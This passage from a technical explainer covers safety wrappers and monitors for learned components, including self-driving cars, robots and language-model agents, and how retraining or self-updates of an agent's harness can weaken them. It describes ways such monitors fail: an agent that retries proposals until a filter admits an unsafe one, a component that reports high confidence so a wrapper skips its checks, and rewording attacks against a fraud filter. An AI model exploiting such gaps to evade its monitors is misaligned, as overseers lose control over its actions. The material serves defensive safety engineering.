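| No delay and no limits | Stops just short |

The last two rows assume that the brakes reach full force instantly, so they are optimistic. They still suggest that removing the delay would have helped much less if the limits had stayed in place. The numbers in a wrapper can look reasonable separately and be dangerous in combination, so designers should test them together.

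The car had Volvo's emergency braking system, but Uber's design switched it off whenever the self-driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided a collision in 17, partly because slowing the car gave her time to get clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. In the 18 months before the crash, its self-driving test vehicles had been in 37 crashes and incidents, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute them to needless braking. But false alarms justify different thresholds for different actions. A needless beep does very little harm, so the alert should have sounded as soon as the software detected a possible emergency. The car could then have braked gently while the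 software checked. False alarms cannot justify withholding the brakes once a crash is unavoidable, since a slower impact does less harm. The NTSB found that this part of the design had increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber later changed it.

### When measurements should replace a default

Engineers should replace some of a wrapper's default values before deployment with measurements they can take without waiting for an accident. For example, they can measure a car's response time and braking before it drives in traffic, and a company can time how long its staff take to answer an agent's request for approval.

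Once the system is in use, the first data come from false alarms. A monitor may stop the car needlessly every day but miss a real hazard only once in several years. Designers who adjust the threshold after each complaint will therefore tend to make the monitor less sensitive. To counter this, they should test every change against staged hazards, such as a dummy pushed into the car's path, and reject it if the share of hazards detected falls below a minimum they set beforehand.

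Designers should replace a default threshold on a probability once they have enough recorded outcomes to check that probability. If a monitor reports a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, a designer would need about 10,000 such cases to expect ten harmful ones. With enough labelled examples, conformal calibration can set a threshold with a stated error rate, and conservative priors can help estimate the whole system's failure rate while failures are still rare. The data must also come from the conditions in which the number will apply, so a million kilometres on dry roads cannot justify the braking figure for ice.

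A designer can make a default testable by writing down what it implies. Choosing b_min = 4 m/s² for wet roads might mean predicting that fewer than one emergency stop in 1,000 will be weaker than that. If engineers carry out 3,000 stops on a representative range of wet roads, tyres and brake conditions, and none is weaker, they can be 95 per cent confident that the prediction is right. If several are weaker, they have found the mistake without a collision.

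A long run without accidents is much weaker evidence. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but only a trip with a real emergency could test the one-second delay.

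## What happens to a wrapper when the component changes

Developers retrain learned components far more often than they rebuild the wrappers around them. A self-driving car company may release a driver retrained on data from its cars every few months and keep the same brake monitor each time. If the monitor's coverage was 0.76 with the old driver, it may be different with the new one, and testing only the driver would not reveal the change.

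Terrosi and colleagues found in simulation that this assumption can fail badly, but Wan and colleagues prove that some wrappers let developers replace the component without repeating the safety argument. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of safety claim.

### A driver at five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source city simulator, and saved the network at five stages of training. The hand-written brake monitor stayed the same throughout. It compared successive lidar scans, which the network did not use, to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object ahead.

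Each version of the driver faced the same 2,400 scenarios: 150 routes, each in four traffic conditions, with four random variations per condition. The default traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other conditions doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. The researchers first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the run with the monitor, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. This limit prevented an earlier false alarm from slowing the car enough that it never met the hazard.

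Stages 2 and 5 produced the two safest drivers. The table gives crashes per kilometre for each, alone and with the monitor.

| Traffic | Alone: stage 2 | Alone: stage 5 | Coverage: stage 2 | Coverage: stage 5 | With monitor: stage 2 | With monitor: stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.130 | 0.147 |
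| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.192 | 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the stage 5 driver crashed 26 per cent less than the stage 2 driver without the monitor, but 18 per cent more with it. The car with the monitor also crashed 4 to 14 per cent more at stage 5 in the other three conditions. Averaged over all four conditions, its crash rate rose from 0.154 per kilometre at stage 2 to 0.174 at stage 5. An engineer who assumed that coverage had not changed since stage 2 would have predicted 0.107, 39 per cent too low.

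The assumption held between stages 1 and 2, when the driver's own crash rate in default traffic nearly halved, from 0.95 to 0.50, and coverage stayed at 0.76. But an engineer who tested only the driver could not have known that coverage would stay the same after that update and fall later.

The fall in coverage is better established than the rise in crashes. Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but each stage had 600 runs in each traffic condition, and so at most 600 crashes. Even if every run ended in a crash, the 18 per cent rise would be less than two standard errors, so chance could produce it. On the same assumption, the fall in coverage from 0.75 to 0.60 would be more than five standard errors. The crash rate rose in all four conditions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though all five versions came from a single training run.

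### Why better training lowered coverage

In default traffic, the monitor prevented 0.38 crashes per kilometre at stage 2 and missed 0.12. At stage 5, it prevented 0.17 and missed about 0.125. Training had taught the driver to avoid more than half of the crashes that the monitor used to prevent, but had not reduced the number that the monitor missed.

This alone would lower coverage without making the car more dangerous. The car will crash more often with the monitor only if the errors that the monitor misses also become more frequent. With twice as many vehicles, the crashes that the monitor missed rose from 0.17 to 0.20 per kilometre, while those it prevented fell from 0.52 to 0.31. Terrosi and colleagues do not break these crashes down by type.

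Suppose an AI driver makes two kinds of dangerous error. It sometimes fails to brake for a vehicle in plain view, and the monitor prevents nine in ten of these crashes. It also sometimes pulls out too close to another vehicle, and the monitor prevents only one in ten of those crashes because by then it is usually too late to brake.

| Driver | Failures to brake, per 1,000 km | Bad pull-outs, per 1,000 km | Coverage | Crashes with monitor, per 1,000 km |
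|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 10 | 0.74 | 13 |
| Retrained, equally cautious at junctions | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Retrained, bolder at junctions | 10 | 15 | 0.42 | 14.5 |

The bolder driver makes half as many dangerous errors as the original, but it crashes more often than the original when both run with the monitor. Training that rewards shorter journeys could plausibly make a driver bolder in this way.

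Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would lower coverage further. It probably would, unless the monitor's rule is as complete as the one for the Neural Simplex rover, because penalising a network whenever the monitor fires removes only the errors the monitor can detect.

The researchers present their experiment as proof that the problem can exist, not that it is common. A fully trained driver might behave differently from their deliberately undertrained one. Their set-up also prevented the monitor from causing crashes. On a real road, a better driver might attempt bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely, and the monitor might respond with risky emergency braking. No replication seems to have appeared since 2022, so nobody knows how often retraining has this effect.

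### Guarantees that hold for any component

Wan and colleagues consider a wrapper that works out a set of permitted actions before each decision. The component may choose any action in the set, and if it proposes anything else, the fallback takes over. An action counts as unsafe if the wrapper can no longer be sure of avoiding harm after it. The first half of their separation theorem then follows in three steps:

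1. The component can carry out an unsafe action only if the permitted set contains one.
2. A component that knew everything about the situation and wanted to cause harm could choose an unsafe action whenever the set contained one.
3. Therefore, the highest probability with which any component could carry out an unsafe action equals the probability that the set contains one.

Retraining cannot raise this probability, because the calculation already allows for the worst possible component. The second half of the theorem extends the result to a whole run of T decisions:

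probability of harm ≤ ᾱ₁ + ᾱ₂ + … + ᾱ_T + η

Here ᾱₜ is an upper limit on the probability that the set at step t contains an unsafe action, and η is the probability that the proof behind the fallback does not hold in practice. The bound stays the same even if someone replaces the component halfway through the run.

This sum grows quickly. If each ᾱₜ is one in a million and the wrapper checks ten times a second, it reaches 3.6 per cent after an hour's driving. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend confining the statistical uncertainty to the estimate of the system's state. The sensors supply a range that contains the true state throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ. The wrapper then permits only actions that are safe for every state in the range, which it can check by ordinary calculation. The bound becomes Γ + η, regardless of the number of decisions.

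In the earlier example of a control barrier function, a car travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m from a stalled van, had to brake at 2.4 m/s² or harder. If the lidar can only place the van between 29 and 31 m away, the wrapper should assume 29 m and require at least 2.7 m/s². The wrapper will then reject any gentler braking the network proposes. The ranges for all the relevant quantities have to hold at the same time. Thirteen independent measurements, each with a 95 per cent range, would all be within their ranges only 51 per cent of the time.

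The theorem applies only if every action must pass through a single wrapper and the wrapper never relaxes its checks based on what the component reports. If the wrapper skips a check whenever the network reports high confidence, a network that always reports high confidence bypasses the wrapper entirely. The theorem also does not guarantee that the system will be useful. A badly retrained component would trigger the fallback more often, and the trade-off between risk and usefulness under ambiguous readings still applies. The paper reports no experiments.

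### Why it is not enough to check proposals one at a time

Many filters assess each proposed action separately instead of working out a safe set, which is why the planner in the earlier example could get bad actions through by trying repeatedly. If a filter wrongly admits each unsafe proposal with probability α, and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of k unsafe proposals gets through is

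1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

With α at 5 per cent, this gives the figures quoted earlier, 40 per cent for ten tries and 92 per cent for fifty.

The probability that the filter admits at least one unsafe proposal depends on how its errors are related. If it never makes two mistakes in the same situation, the probability is kα, where k is the number of unsafe proposals and α is the 5 per cent chance of admitting any one of them. This reaches 50 per cent after ten proposals and 100 per cent after twenty. If the filter always admits either all of the unsafe proposals or none, the probability stays at 5 per cent however many the component submits. Developers seldom know which case applies, so they should plan for the higher probability.

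Retraining can therefore weaken a filter's protection without changing its measured error rate. Suppose the old agent gave up after two rejected proposals, and the new one tries ten. If errors are independent, the risk in such a situation rises from about 10 per cent to 40 per cent. Developers could cap the number of tries or make the filter stricter. To keep the total risk over ten tries to no more than 5 per cent, however the errors are related, they would need to cut the filter's error rate to 0.5 per cent per proposal.

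### Why the two results do not conflict

Terrosi and colleagues' monitor did not meet the theorem's conditions, because it let through some actions that led to crashes. If a driver made only errors that the monitor missed, the monitor's coverage would be zero. The coverage of 0.76 was an average over one driver's mix of errors, and retraining changed that mix.

A wrapper's worst-case guarantee, such as the invoice agent's £2,000 daily limit, can still hold after the agent is retrained. Average performance is less certain to carry over. A classifier that caught 95 per cent of fraudulent payments in a test may catch a smaller share after retraining, because the new agent may produce more of the frauds the classifier misses.

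Some published guarantees rest on such averages. Al-Eryani describes a bound based on a monitor's reaction delay and its measured rates of missed hazards and false alarms. He considers it the strongest existing result for an imperfect monitor, but it requires errors that are random and well understood. An attacker who can choose the monitor's inputs breaks that assumption. Even without an attacker, retraining the component changes which hazards the monitor faces, so engineers have to measure the rates again.

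Engineers could be more cautious and claim the lowest coverage for any kind of error instead of the average. In the invented example, they would claim only that the monitor prevents one in ten crashes, which is true of all three drivers. That claim would hold however the mixture of errors changed, but not if the component made a new kind of error or a harder version of a familiar one.

### Updates that are safe separately but not together

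A language-model agent can change without retraining. Developers call the software around the model its harness, which includes the agent's memory, standing instructions, reusable procedures and tools. Some agents now update these themselves as they gain experience. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether individually safe updates remain safe when combined, in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*.

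In one illustration, members of an authorised group may open a list of bank accounts. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a new account to the list. Either update alone is harmless, but together they let Bob open an account that nobody meant to show him.

The researchers generated updates with published methods, without any attacker, and kept the language model fixed. For each pair of updates, they ran the same task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was safe in the first three runs, neither update alone spoiled the task, and a violation appeared when both were active. For triples, every smaller combination also had to be safe.

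| Test set | Pairs tested | Unsafe pairs | Triples tested | Unsafe triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 | 138 | 15 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | Too few | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 578 | 3 |

These 43 pairs and 18 triples show that approving each update separately is not enough. Zhang and colleagues did not set out to estimate how common such failures are in real agents, and their results do not show it. The AgentDojo cases are all variants of one refund task and draw on only eleven updates, so many of the 22 failures may have the same cause. The researchers also used only one language model.

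The number of combinations to test grows quickly. With ten versions each of the memory, instructions and tools, there are 1,300 combinations of two or three parts, and one more version of any part adds 120. Re-evaluating the whole harness after each update takes less testing but can reveal failures only in the combinations that the test tasks use. One such method let through 6 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo.

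Zhang and colleagues instead check combinations while the agent works. A language model predicts which stored items could interact, and a monitor checks an action when all the items in one of those combinations are in use. This left three of the original 43 unsafe pairs and required checks on only 20 to 34 per cent of actions. But the checker used each benchmark's own definition of a violation, and a company would rarely have such a clear definition for its own agent.

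A fixed limit outside the harness would avoid some of these failures. If an ordinary program decided who may open each account, and the agent could not edit that program's rules, adding Bob to a group in the agent's instructions would not give him access. The theorem still requires that there be no other routes, and an update may create one by adding a tool, such as one that can edit suppliers' bank details.

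### What to test before each release

For a wrapper with a worst-case guarantee, developers mainly need to confirm that the guarantee's conditions still hold. They should check whether the new version has new tools or permissions, whether the wrapper relies on any information from the component, and whether the system will operate in situations that the fallback's proof does not cover. If a retrained driving model is used in rain for the first time, a proof that assumes dry brakes no longer applies. Developers should still test how often the fallback takes over, since a safe system that keeps stopping may be of little use.

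For a wrapper whose coverage has only been measured, Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the component and wrapper together after every change. Replaying the old version's dangerous errors is a useful check that the wrapper itself still works, but it cannot measure the new coverage, because the new version makes different errors. The tests should also let the wrapper intervene throughout each run, so that the results include any accidents the wrapper causes.

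Measuring a wrapper's coverage takes longer as the component improves, because dangerous errors become rarer. Distinguishing 80 per cent coverage from 85 per cent takes about 900 dangerous errors, as calculated earlier. If the component makes one per 1,000 hours, collecting them takes about 900,000 hours of operation. Simulation can supply more hours, but they help only if the simulated errors resemble the real ones.

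Developers would therefore like to count the old version's safe record towards the new one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, explain that standard statistical methods do not allow this because they assume the failure rate has not changed. Their alternative starts from the assessor's probability φ that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate. Before the new version has driven, even an unlimited accident-free record for the old one supports a confidence of only φ in the new one.

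Accident-free trips by the new version raise that confidence. Suppose φ is 95 per cent, the requirement is at most one accident per million trips, and the assessor thinks the true rate could be as low as one in ten million. If the old version has a very long safe record, the paper's formula gives a confidence of 98 per cent after the new version makes a million accident-free trips, and 99.6 per cent after three million.

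φ is hard to justify. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give an example where there is a reason to accept it: after an independent safety monitor is added, the system should fail only in situations where it would have failed before. Retraining gives no such reason, and Terrosi and colleagues' stage 5 driver shows that evidence about the driver alone is not enough. Developers would need evidence about the driver and monitor together, perhaps from how often earlier updates had made the combination worse. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who has worked on this problem wrote that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and depend heavily on people's prior confidence.

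A new release may also operate in new places. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the robotaxi company Waymo reassesses risk when it enters a new city or adopts a new vehicle platform. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, shows why even a fleet that has had no accidents needs reassessment: its estimated accident rate can rise if it starts to spend more time in conditions where it has had little testing. Suppose the estimate is 1 accident per million miles on dry roads and 20 in heavy rain. Raising the share of miles driven in heavy rain from 2 to 10 per cent roughly doubles the overall estimate, from 1.4 to 2.9 per million.

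If the tests show that the new component does worse with the wrapper, developers can keep the old component or improve the wrapper. A small improvement may be enough. With twice the vehicles, the stage 5 driver would have matched stage 2's crash rate if the monitor's coverage had been 0.66 instead of 0.60. To raise coverage, engineers could have started by examining the crashes the monitor missed.

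## Estimating the uncertainty of a single decision

Release tests measure how a component and its wrapper perform on average over thousands of situations. When a car reads a speed-limit sign through heavy rain, the wrapper has to estimate the uncertainty of that one reading, and the average may be far too optimistic. The classifier's own confidence is also unreliable. Engineers can instead use records of the component's past behavior, either by counting its errors in similar conditions or by comparing the present situation with recorded failures.

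### Counting errors in similar conditions

Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany count errors with what they call an uncertainty wrapper. It is really a monitor, since it only supplies a number, and the rest of the safety wrapper has to act on it. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, traces the uncertainty to three sources:

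- **model fit:** the component makes some errors even on good inputs;
- **input quality:** rain, blur or a dirty lens causes more;
- **scope:** someone may use the component outside the conditions it was built and tested for, such as a reader of German signs in another country.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how the pieces fit together:

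1. People choose factors that affect the error rate and that the car can measure, such as rain, darkness or distance.
2. An algorithm builds a decision tree from past cases. Each branch asks about one factor, and each leaf at the end collects cases with a similar error rate.
3. The engineers run the component on new cases that represent its intended use. They count the errors in each leaf and calculate an upper bound on its error rate.
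4. On the road, the wrapper finds the leaf that matches the present conditions and combines its bound with the probability that the car is out of scope.

If a leaf holds n calibration cases and k errors, a standard upper bound is the error rate u at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) uʲ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 1 − confidence

The counts below are invented, and the confidence is 99.9 per cent.

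| Images in the leaf | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 250 | 1 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

A tree with many small leaves can describe the conditions more precisely, but its bounds will be looser. More leaves also make it more likely that at least one bound is too low. With 50 leaves, each at 99.9 per cent confidence, that chance can reach 5 per cent.

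Suppose the wrapper uses the leaf with 1,000 images and estimates a 0.5 per cent probability that the reading is out of scope. If it treats every out-of-scope reading as wrong, the reading is correct with probability at least 0.985 × 0.995, or about 0.98. The wrapper therefore reports an uncertainty of 2 per cent.

This design combines hand-written and learned parts, and an expert can read the finished tree and object to a branch that makes no sense.

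### Acting on the estimate

A car could use such a number to set a safe following distance. In the earlier example, with both cars at 20 m/s, the gap had to be 62.6 m if the car ahead could brake at 8 m/s². A learned component might estimate from the road surface that the car ahead can brake at only 6 m/s², which would cut the gap to 54.3 m. The shorter gap is dangerous if the estimate is too low.

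*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) compares several ways to handle this. The simplest wrapper accepts the estimate if its uncertainty is below a fixed threshold, and otherwise assumes the worst case of 8 m/s². Alternatively, the component can report an uncertainty for every possible value, and the wrapper picks the lowest value whose chance of being too low is acceptable. If that is 7 m/s², the gap is 59 m. The wrapper could also tolerate more uncertainty at low speeds, where a crash would do less harm. If several inputs are uncertain, they must share the total acceptable uncertainty, so each has a stricter limit.

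### Results from road signs and blood samples

A car reads the same sign many times as it approaches, so it can combine the readings. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) took a majority vote over up to ten images of each German road sign, with simulated rain, haze, dirt and other defects. Voting reduced the average error rate from 7.9 to 5.6 per cent, and the rate at the tenth image was 3.7 per cent.

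Estimating the uncertainty of the vote is harder. The same dirt on the lens can spoil two readings, so their errors may not be independent. Multiplying two 5 per cent chances of error to get 0.25 per cent can therefore understate the risk, and in the tests multiplication underestimated it more than any other method. The researchers instead gave the decision tree extra factors, such as the share of earlier readings that agreed with the vote. For 65.9 per cent of cases, the wrapper could then put the probability of error at no more than 0.72 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. A leaf of the tree needs about 956 independent images to support that bound, even with no errors among them.

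The calibration images were not fully independent, because the researchers reused each of 392 photographed approaches to signs under 28 simulated settings. Treating the images as independent will probably give a bound that is too low. The test set showed no overconfidence, but the researchers built it the same way.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied an uncertainty wrapper to neural networks that identify types of white blood cell. The wrapper turned the uncertainty about individual cells into a range for each cell type's share of a blood sample. The ranges tended to be wider where the networks were less accurate, and most included the true share, but some were too narrow to include it.

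Jöckel and colleagues suggest that dependence between cells may be the reason. Their calibration data contained 2.3 million cells from only 33 blood samples. In the extreme case where the network got either all or none of each donor's cells right, the data would amount to 33 observations. Even with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would then be no lower than 13 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. The researchers considered it nearly impossible in practice to collect enough samples for the cells to be independent.

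### Jumps at the edge of a leaf

A decision tree can also give very different uncertainty estimates for nearly identical situations. If the tree splits at 15 m, pedestrians at 14.9 m and 15.1 m fall in different leaves, and the estimate may jump although the image has barely changed. If the wrapper's threshold lies between the two estimates, small errors in the measured distance could switch the fallback on and off.

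Gerber and colleagues tried five ways of smoothing the jumps in the single tree's estimates in simulated pedestrian detection, and all five made the estimates more overconfident. Averaging many trees gave the best overall accuracy, with a mean squared error of 0.119 against 0.122 for the single tree. But about half of the averaged trees' error came from underestimating the risk, compared with almost none of the single tree's error. For a safety wrapper, jumps are usually a smaller problem than overconfidence, so engineers can keep the single tree and, as in Neural Simplex, set a stricter condition for returning control to the component.

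### Setting a threshold from recorded failures

Conformal calibration needs no tree. It starts from any score that is meant to rise with danger, such as how unusual a camera image looks. Suppose engineers have recorded the scores of n failures and set the alarm to sound at the lowest of them or above. The chance of missing the next failure follows from its rank:

1. The monitor misses the new failure only if its score is below all n recorded scores.
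2. If the new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 failures is equally likely, each is equally likely to have the lowest score.
3. The new failure therefore has the lowest score with probability at most 1/(n + 1). (Ties can only reduce this.)

With 19 recorded failures, the monitor misses a new one with probability at most 1/20, or 5 per cent. More generally, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking gives probabilities of the form k/(n + 1), where n is the number of recorded failures and k is the rank, counting from the lowest, of the score used as the threshold. With 99 failures, engineers could set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and keep the probability of a miss at or below 5 per cent, so a single odd failure would no longer determine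 the threshold.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used this approach for driver warnings and robotic grasping in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their bound is slightly looser, so their algorithm needs more than 19 failures for a 5 per cent target. They recommend about 30.

The proof does not require the score to predict failures well. If the score were random noise, a threshold based on 19 failures would still miss only 5 per cent of new failures, but it would also raise an alarm in about 95 per cent of safe situations. Having too few recorded failures can also lead to many false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that, with nine recorded failures, a monitor that uses only the order of the scores cannot guarantee a 5 per cent miss rate unless it raises false alarms in at least half of safe situations.

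The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of failures that engineers might have recorded, and a particular set of 19 may be unrepresentative. For continuous scores, the chance that the resulting threshold misses more than 5 per cent of failures is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 per cent, and the chance that it misses more than 10 per cent is about 14 per cent. Engineers would need 59 recorded failures to be 95 per cent confident that their threshold misses no more than 5 per cent.

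Luo and colleagues point out that most drivers will face at most one serious collision, so a low chance of a missed warning each time is reassuring to them. A manufacturer with a large fleet also has to worry that many warnings could fail together. The researchers found little correlation between failures in two driving datasets, but their guarantee does not rule out correlated failures.

A 5 per cent miss rate also differs from a 5 per cent uncertainty in a leaf, which is the chance that a reading is wrong in the present conditions. The miss rate is the chance that there is no alarm when a failure is coming. If one situation in 1,000 leads to a failure and false alarms are rare, a situation without an alarm has only about a one in 20,000 chance of leading to one. Engineers therefore need to know how common failures are to turn a miss rate into the uncertainty of a single decision.

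### When conditions change

The ranking argument fails if new failures differ systematically from the recorded ones. Let P be the distribution of failures during calibration and P′ the distribution in use. Their total variation distance, TV(P, P′), which earlier measured how different two situations' readings were, limits how far the probability of a miss can rise:

probability of a miss ≤ 1/(n + 1) + TV(P, P′)

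If 10 per cent of the failures during use are of a new kind that the score never detects, and the rest are like the old ones, the miss rate can reach 0.9 × 5 + 10 = 14.5 per cent, just under the bound of 15 per cent.

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) include this term in their guarantee for a controller that always keeps a fallback plan available. (MPC, or model predictive control, replans at every step.) They tested the controller on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained only on clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position from camera images. The monitor scored how unusual each image looked, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

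The images within one run are too similar to count as separate evidence, so the researchers calibrated on the first moment in each run when the network's error became too large. They used 100 runs in varied weather for calibration and tested on 900 more. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms at a 5 per cent target. With a 10 per cent target, the aircraft never left the runway, although without the fallback it would have done so in over 80 per cent of the runs that the fallback interrupted.

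In that experiment the shift term was zero, because the researchers drew the calibration and test weather from the same distribution and used the same controller throughout. Sinha and colleagues say that outside such an experiment, nobody can bound the term tightly without further assumptions. A team that moves the aircraft to a snowier airport therefore needs new calibration runs there, since it cannot look up the shift and add it.

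Retraining the component can also shift the failures, and it makes the error rates in a tree's leaves out of date, since they describe the earlier version of the classifier.

### Is the alarm worth acting on?

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor's false-alarm rate can rise well above the level it was calibrated to give. The researchers studied simulated robot arms whose neural networks turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One monitor predicted failures from the network's internal activity. The researchers used validation data to set its threshold so that it would give false alarms on 5 per cent of successful attempts, but on held-out tasks the rate averaged 26.5 per cent.

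They did not present these thresholds as conformal, so the result does not contradict the theorem. A conformal threshold would have had no guarantee on the new tasks either. A simpler monitor, which counted the steps since the arm last moved appreciably, reached 7.25 per cent when tested on familiar tasks. The two monitors differ in other ways, so the change of task may not explain the whole gap.

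The study also asks whether stopping the robot at an alarm saves more than it costs. For the simple monitor, the calculation for one of the robot networks runs as follows:

- The robot fails in 13.7 per cent of attempts, always by running out of time at step 220.
- The monitor raises an alarm in 87.9 per cent of these failures, at step 133 on average, which saves 87 steps.
- The researchers price a reset at 1 and a typical successful attempt at 0.1. At that price, 87 steps are worth about 0.09 resets.
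- A false alarm costs about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to start again and may then fail.

The false-alarm rate at which costs and savings balance is

(0.137/0.863) × 0.879 × 0.09/1.24 ≈ 1 per cent

The monitor's rate was 7.25 per cent, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would be worth using only if its rate were below about 3 per cent. None of the monitors clearly beat doing nothing in the two main test conditions. One did reduce losses in some tests of a deliberately weakened robot, with the largest reduction where 34 per cent of attempts failed.

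These monitors often did well on conventional measures of prediction, but those measures can be misleading here. Every failure was a timeout, so a score based only on how long an attempt had lasted could separate failures from successes perfectly.

The result depends heavily on how much harm a failure does. In the simulation, a failed attempt wasted time but broke nothing. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to ten resets, and stopping at the alarm prevented it, the same reasoning would allow a false-alarm rate of about 50 per cent. The study therefore doesn't justify removing a monitor that prevents crashes, though it does give a good reason to calculate what false-alarm rate is acceptable.

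The value of an alarm also depends on the fallback. The researchers restored failed attempts to earlier points and let the robot try again from each. Of 66 failures, only 14 had a point from which the robot would probably have succeeded by carrying on. Letting it also use a short scripted manoeuvre to free itself raised that number to 34. The same manoeuvre made recovery less likely for the weakened robot, so a fallback that helps one component may not help another.

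### Failures missing from the records

An uncertainty wrapper can assign its lowest uncertainty to a decision that is unsafe for a reason nobody considered. Suppose someone has put a sticker on a stop sign, and the tree's factors cover only weather and image quality. On a clear day, the image will fall into the leaf for dry, sharp images, where errors are rarest. A scope check would help only if it measured something that the sticker changes. The road-sign and blood-cell studies both omitted the scope check because all their data were in scope, so they don't show how well it works.

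Conformal calibration covers some kinds of failure that are missing from the records. If a kind of failure was as likely to occur during calibration as in use, but happens not to be among the 19 recorded cases, the 5 per cent guarantee already allows for it. Even a kind that makes up 15 per cent of all failures would be absent from 19 records about 5 per cent of the time. The guarantee does not cover a failure that could not have occurred during calibration, such as one caused by a tool that an agent received later.

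The misses may also fall entirely on one group. If 5 per cent of a car's failures involve cyclists, a monitor could miss every one of them and still meet a 5 per cent target for missed failures. Engineers could set a separate threshold for cyclists, but that would require 19 recorded failures involving cyclists.

Feldman and colleagues built a monitor for drones. A person first watches a drone fly, often in simulation, and stops any flight that looks unsafe. The monitor later raises an alarm when the drone comes close enough to a state in which the person stopped a flight. It raises no alarm for a danger unlike any of those states, however serious.

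A novelty detector could cover part of this gap by raising an alarm when a situation is unlike all recorded cases, safe or unsafe. The wrapper should then report 100 per cent uncertainty, which the Fraunhofer researchers define as not knowing whether the output is wrong, rather than being certain that it is. The fallback would take over more often in unfamiliar but harmless conditions, and the detector could still miss a new danger that looks ordinary.

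Deliberate attacks are harder still, because an attacker can look for such cases. If a company calibrates a fraud filter for its invoice agent on 19 known scams, the next scammer may reword a message until it scores below the threshold. That message is not exchangeable with the old ones, so the 5 per cent figure no longer applies.

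## Estimating how often the whole system will fail

The most direct way to estimate how often a car will cause harm, with its component, monitor and fallback working together, is to test the whole system on many demands. A demand is an occasion when a system has to act correctly to avoid harm, such as when a car approaches a stalled van or a fraudulent invoice arrives. A regulator cannot work out how often the car will cause harm from the uncertainty of each decision.

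### Testing without a failure

Suppose the system fails on each demand with an unknown probability p, and it passes n independent demands without a failure. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

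p ≈ 3/n

If a system handles 3,000 demands without failure, that supports a claim that its failure probability is at most 10⁻³ per demand, and 300,000 failure-free demands support 10⁻⁵. A single failure in n demands raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so engineers would need about 4,700 demands to support 10⁻³.

Testing a software agent on 300,000 demands may be practical. If each simulated invoice takes a minute, a hundred machines could finish in about two days. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* sets out the conditions for using such a record as evidence. The software must not change during testing, the inputs must follow the same distribution as in future use, and the testers must notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

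### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Showing that an aircraft system fails less than once per billion hours would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years for one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure. The requirement is still reasonable, because at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

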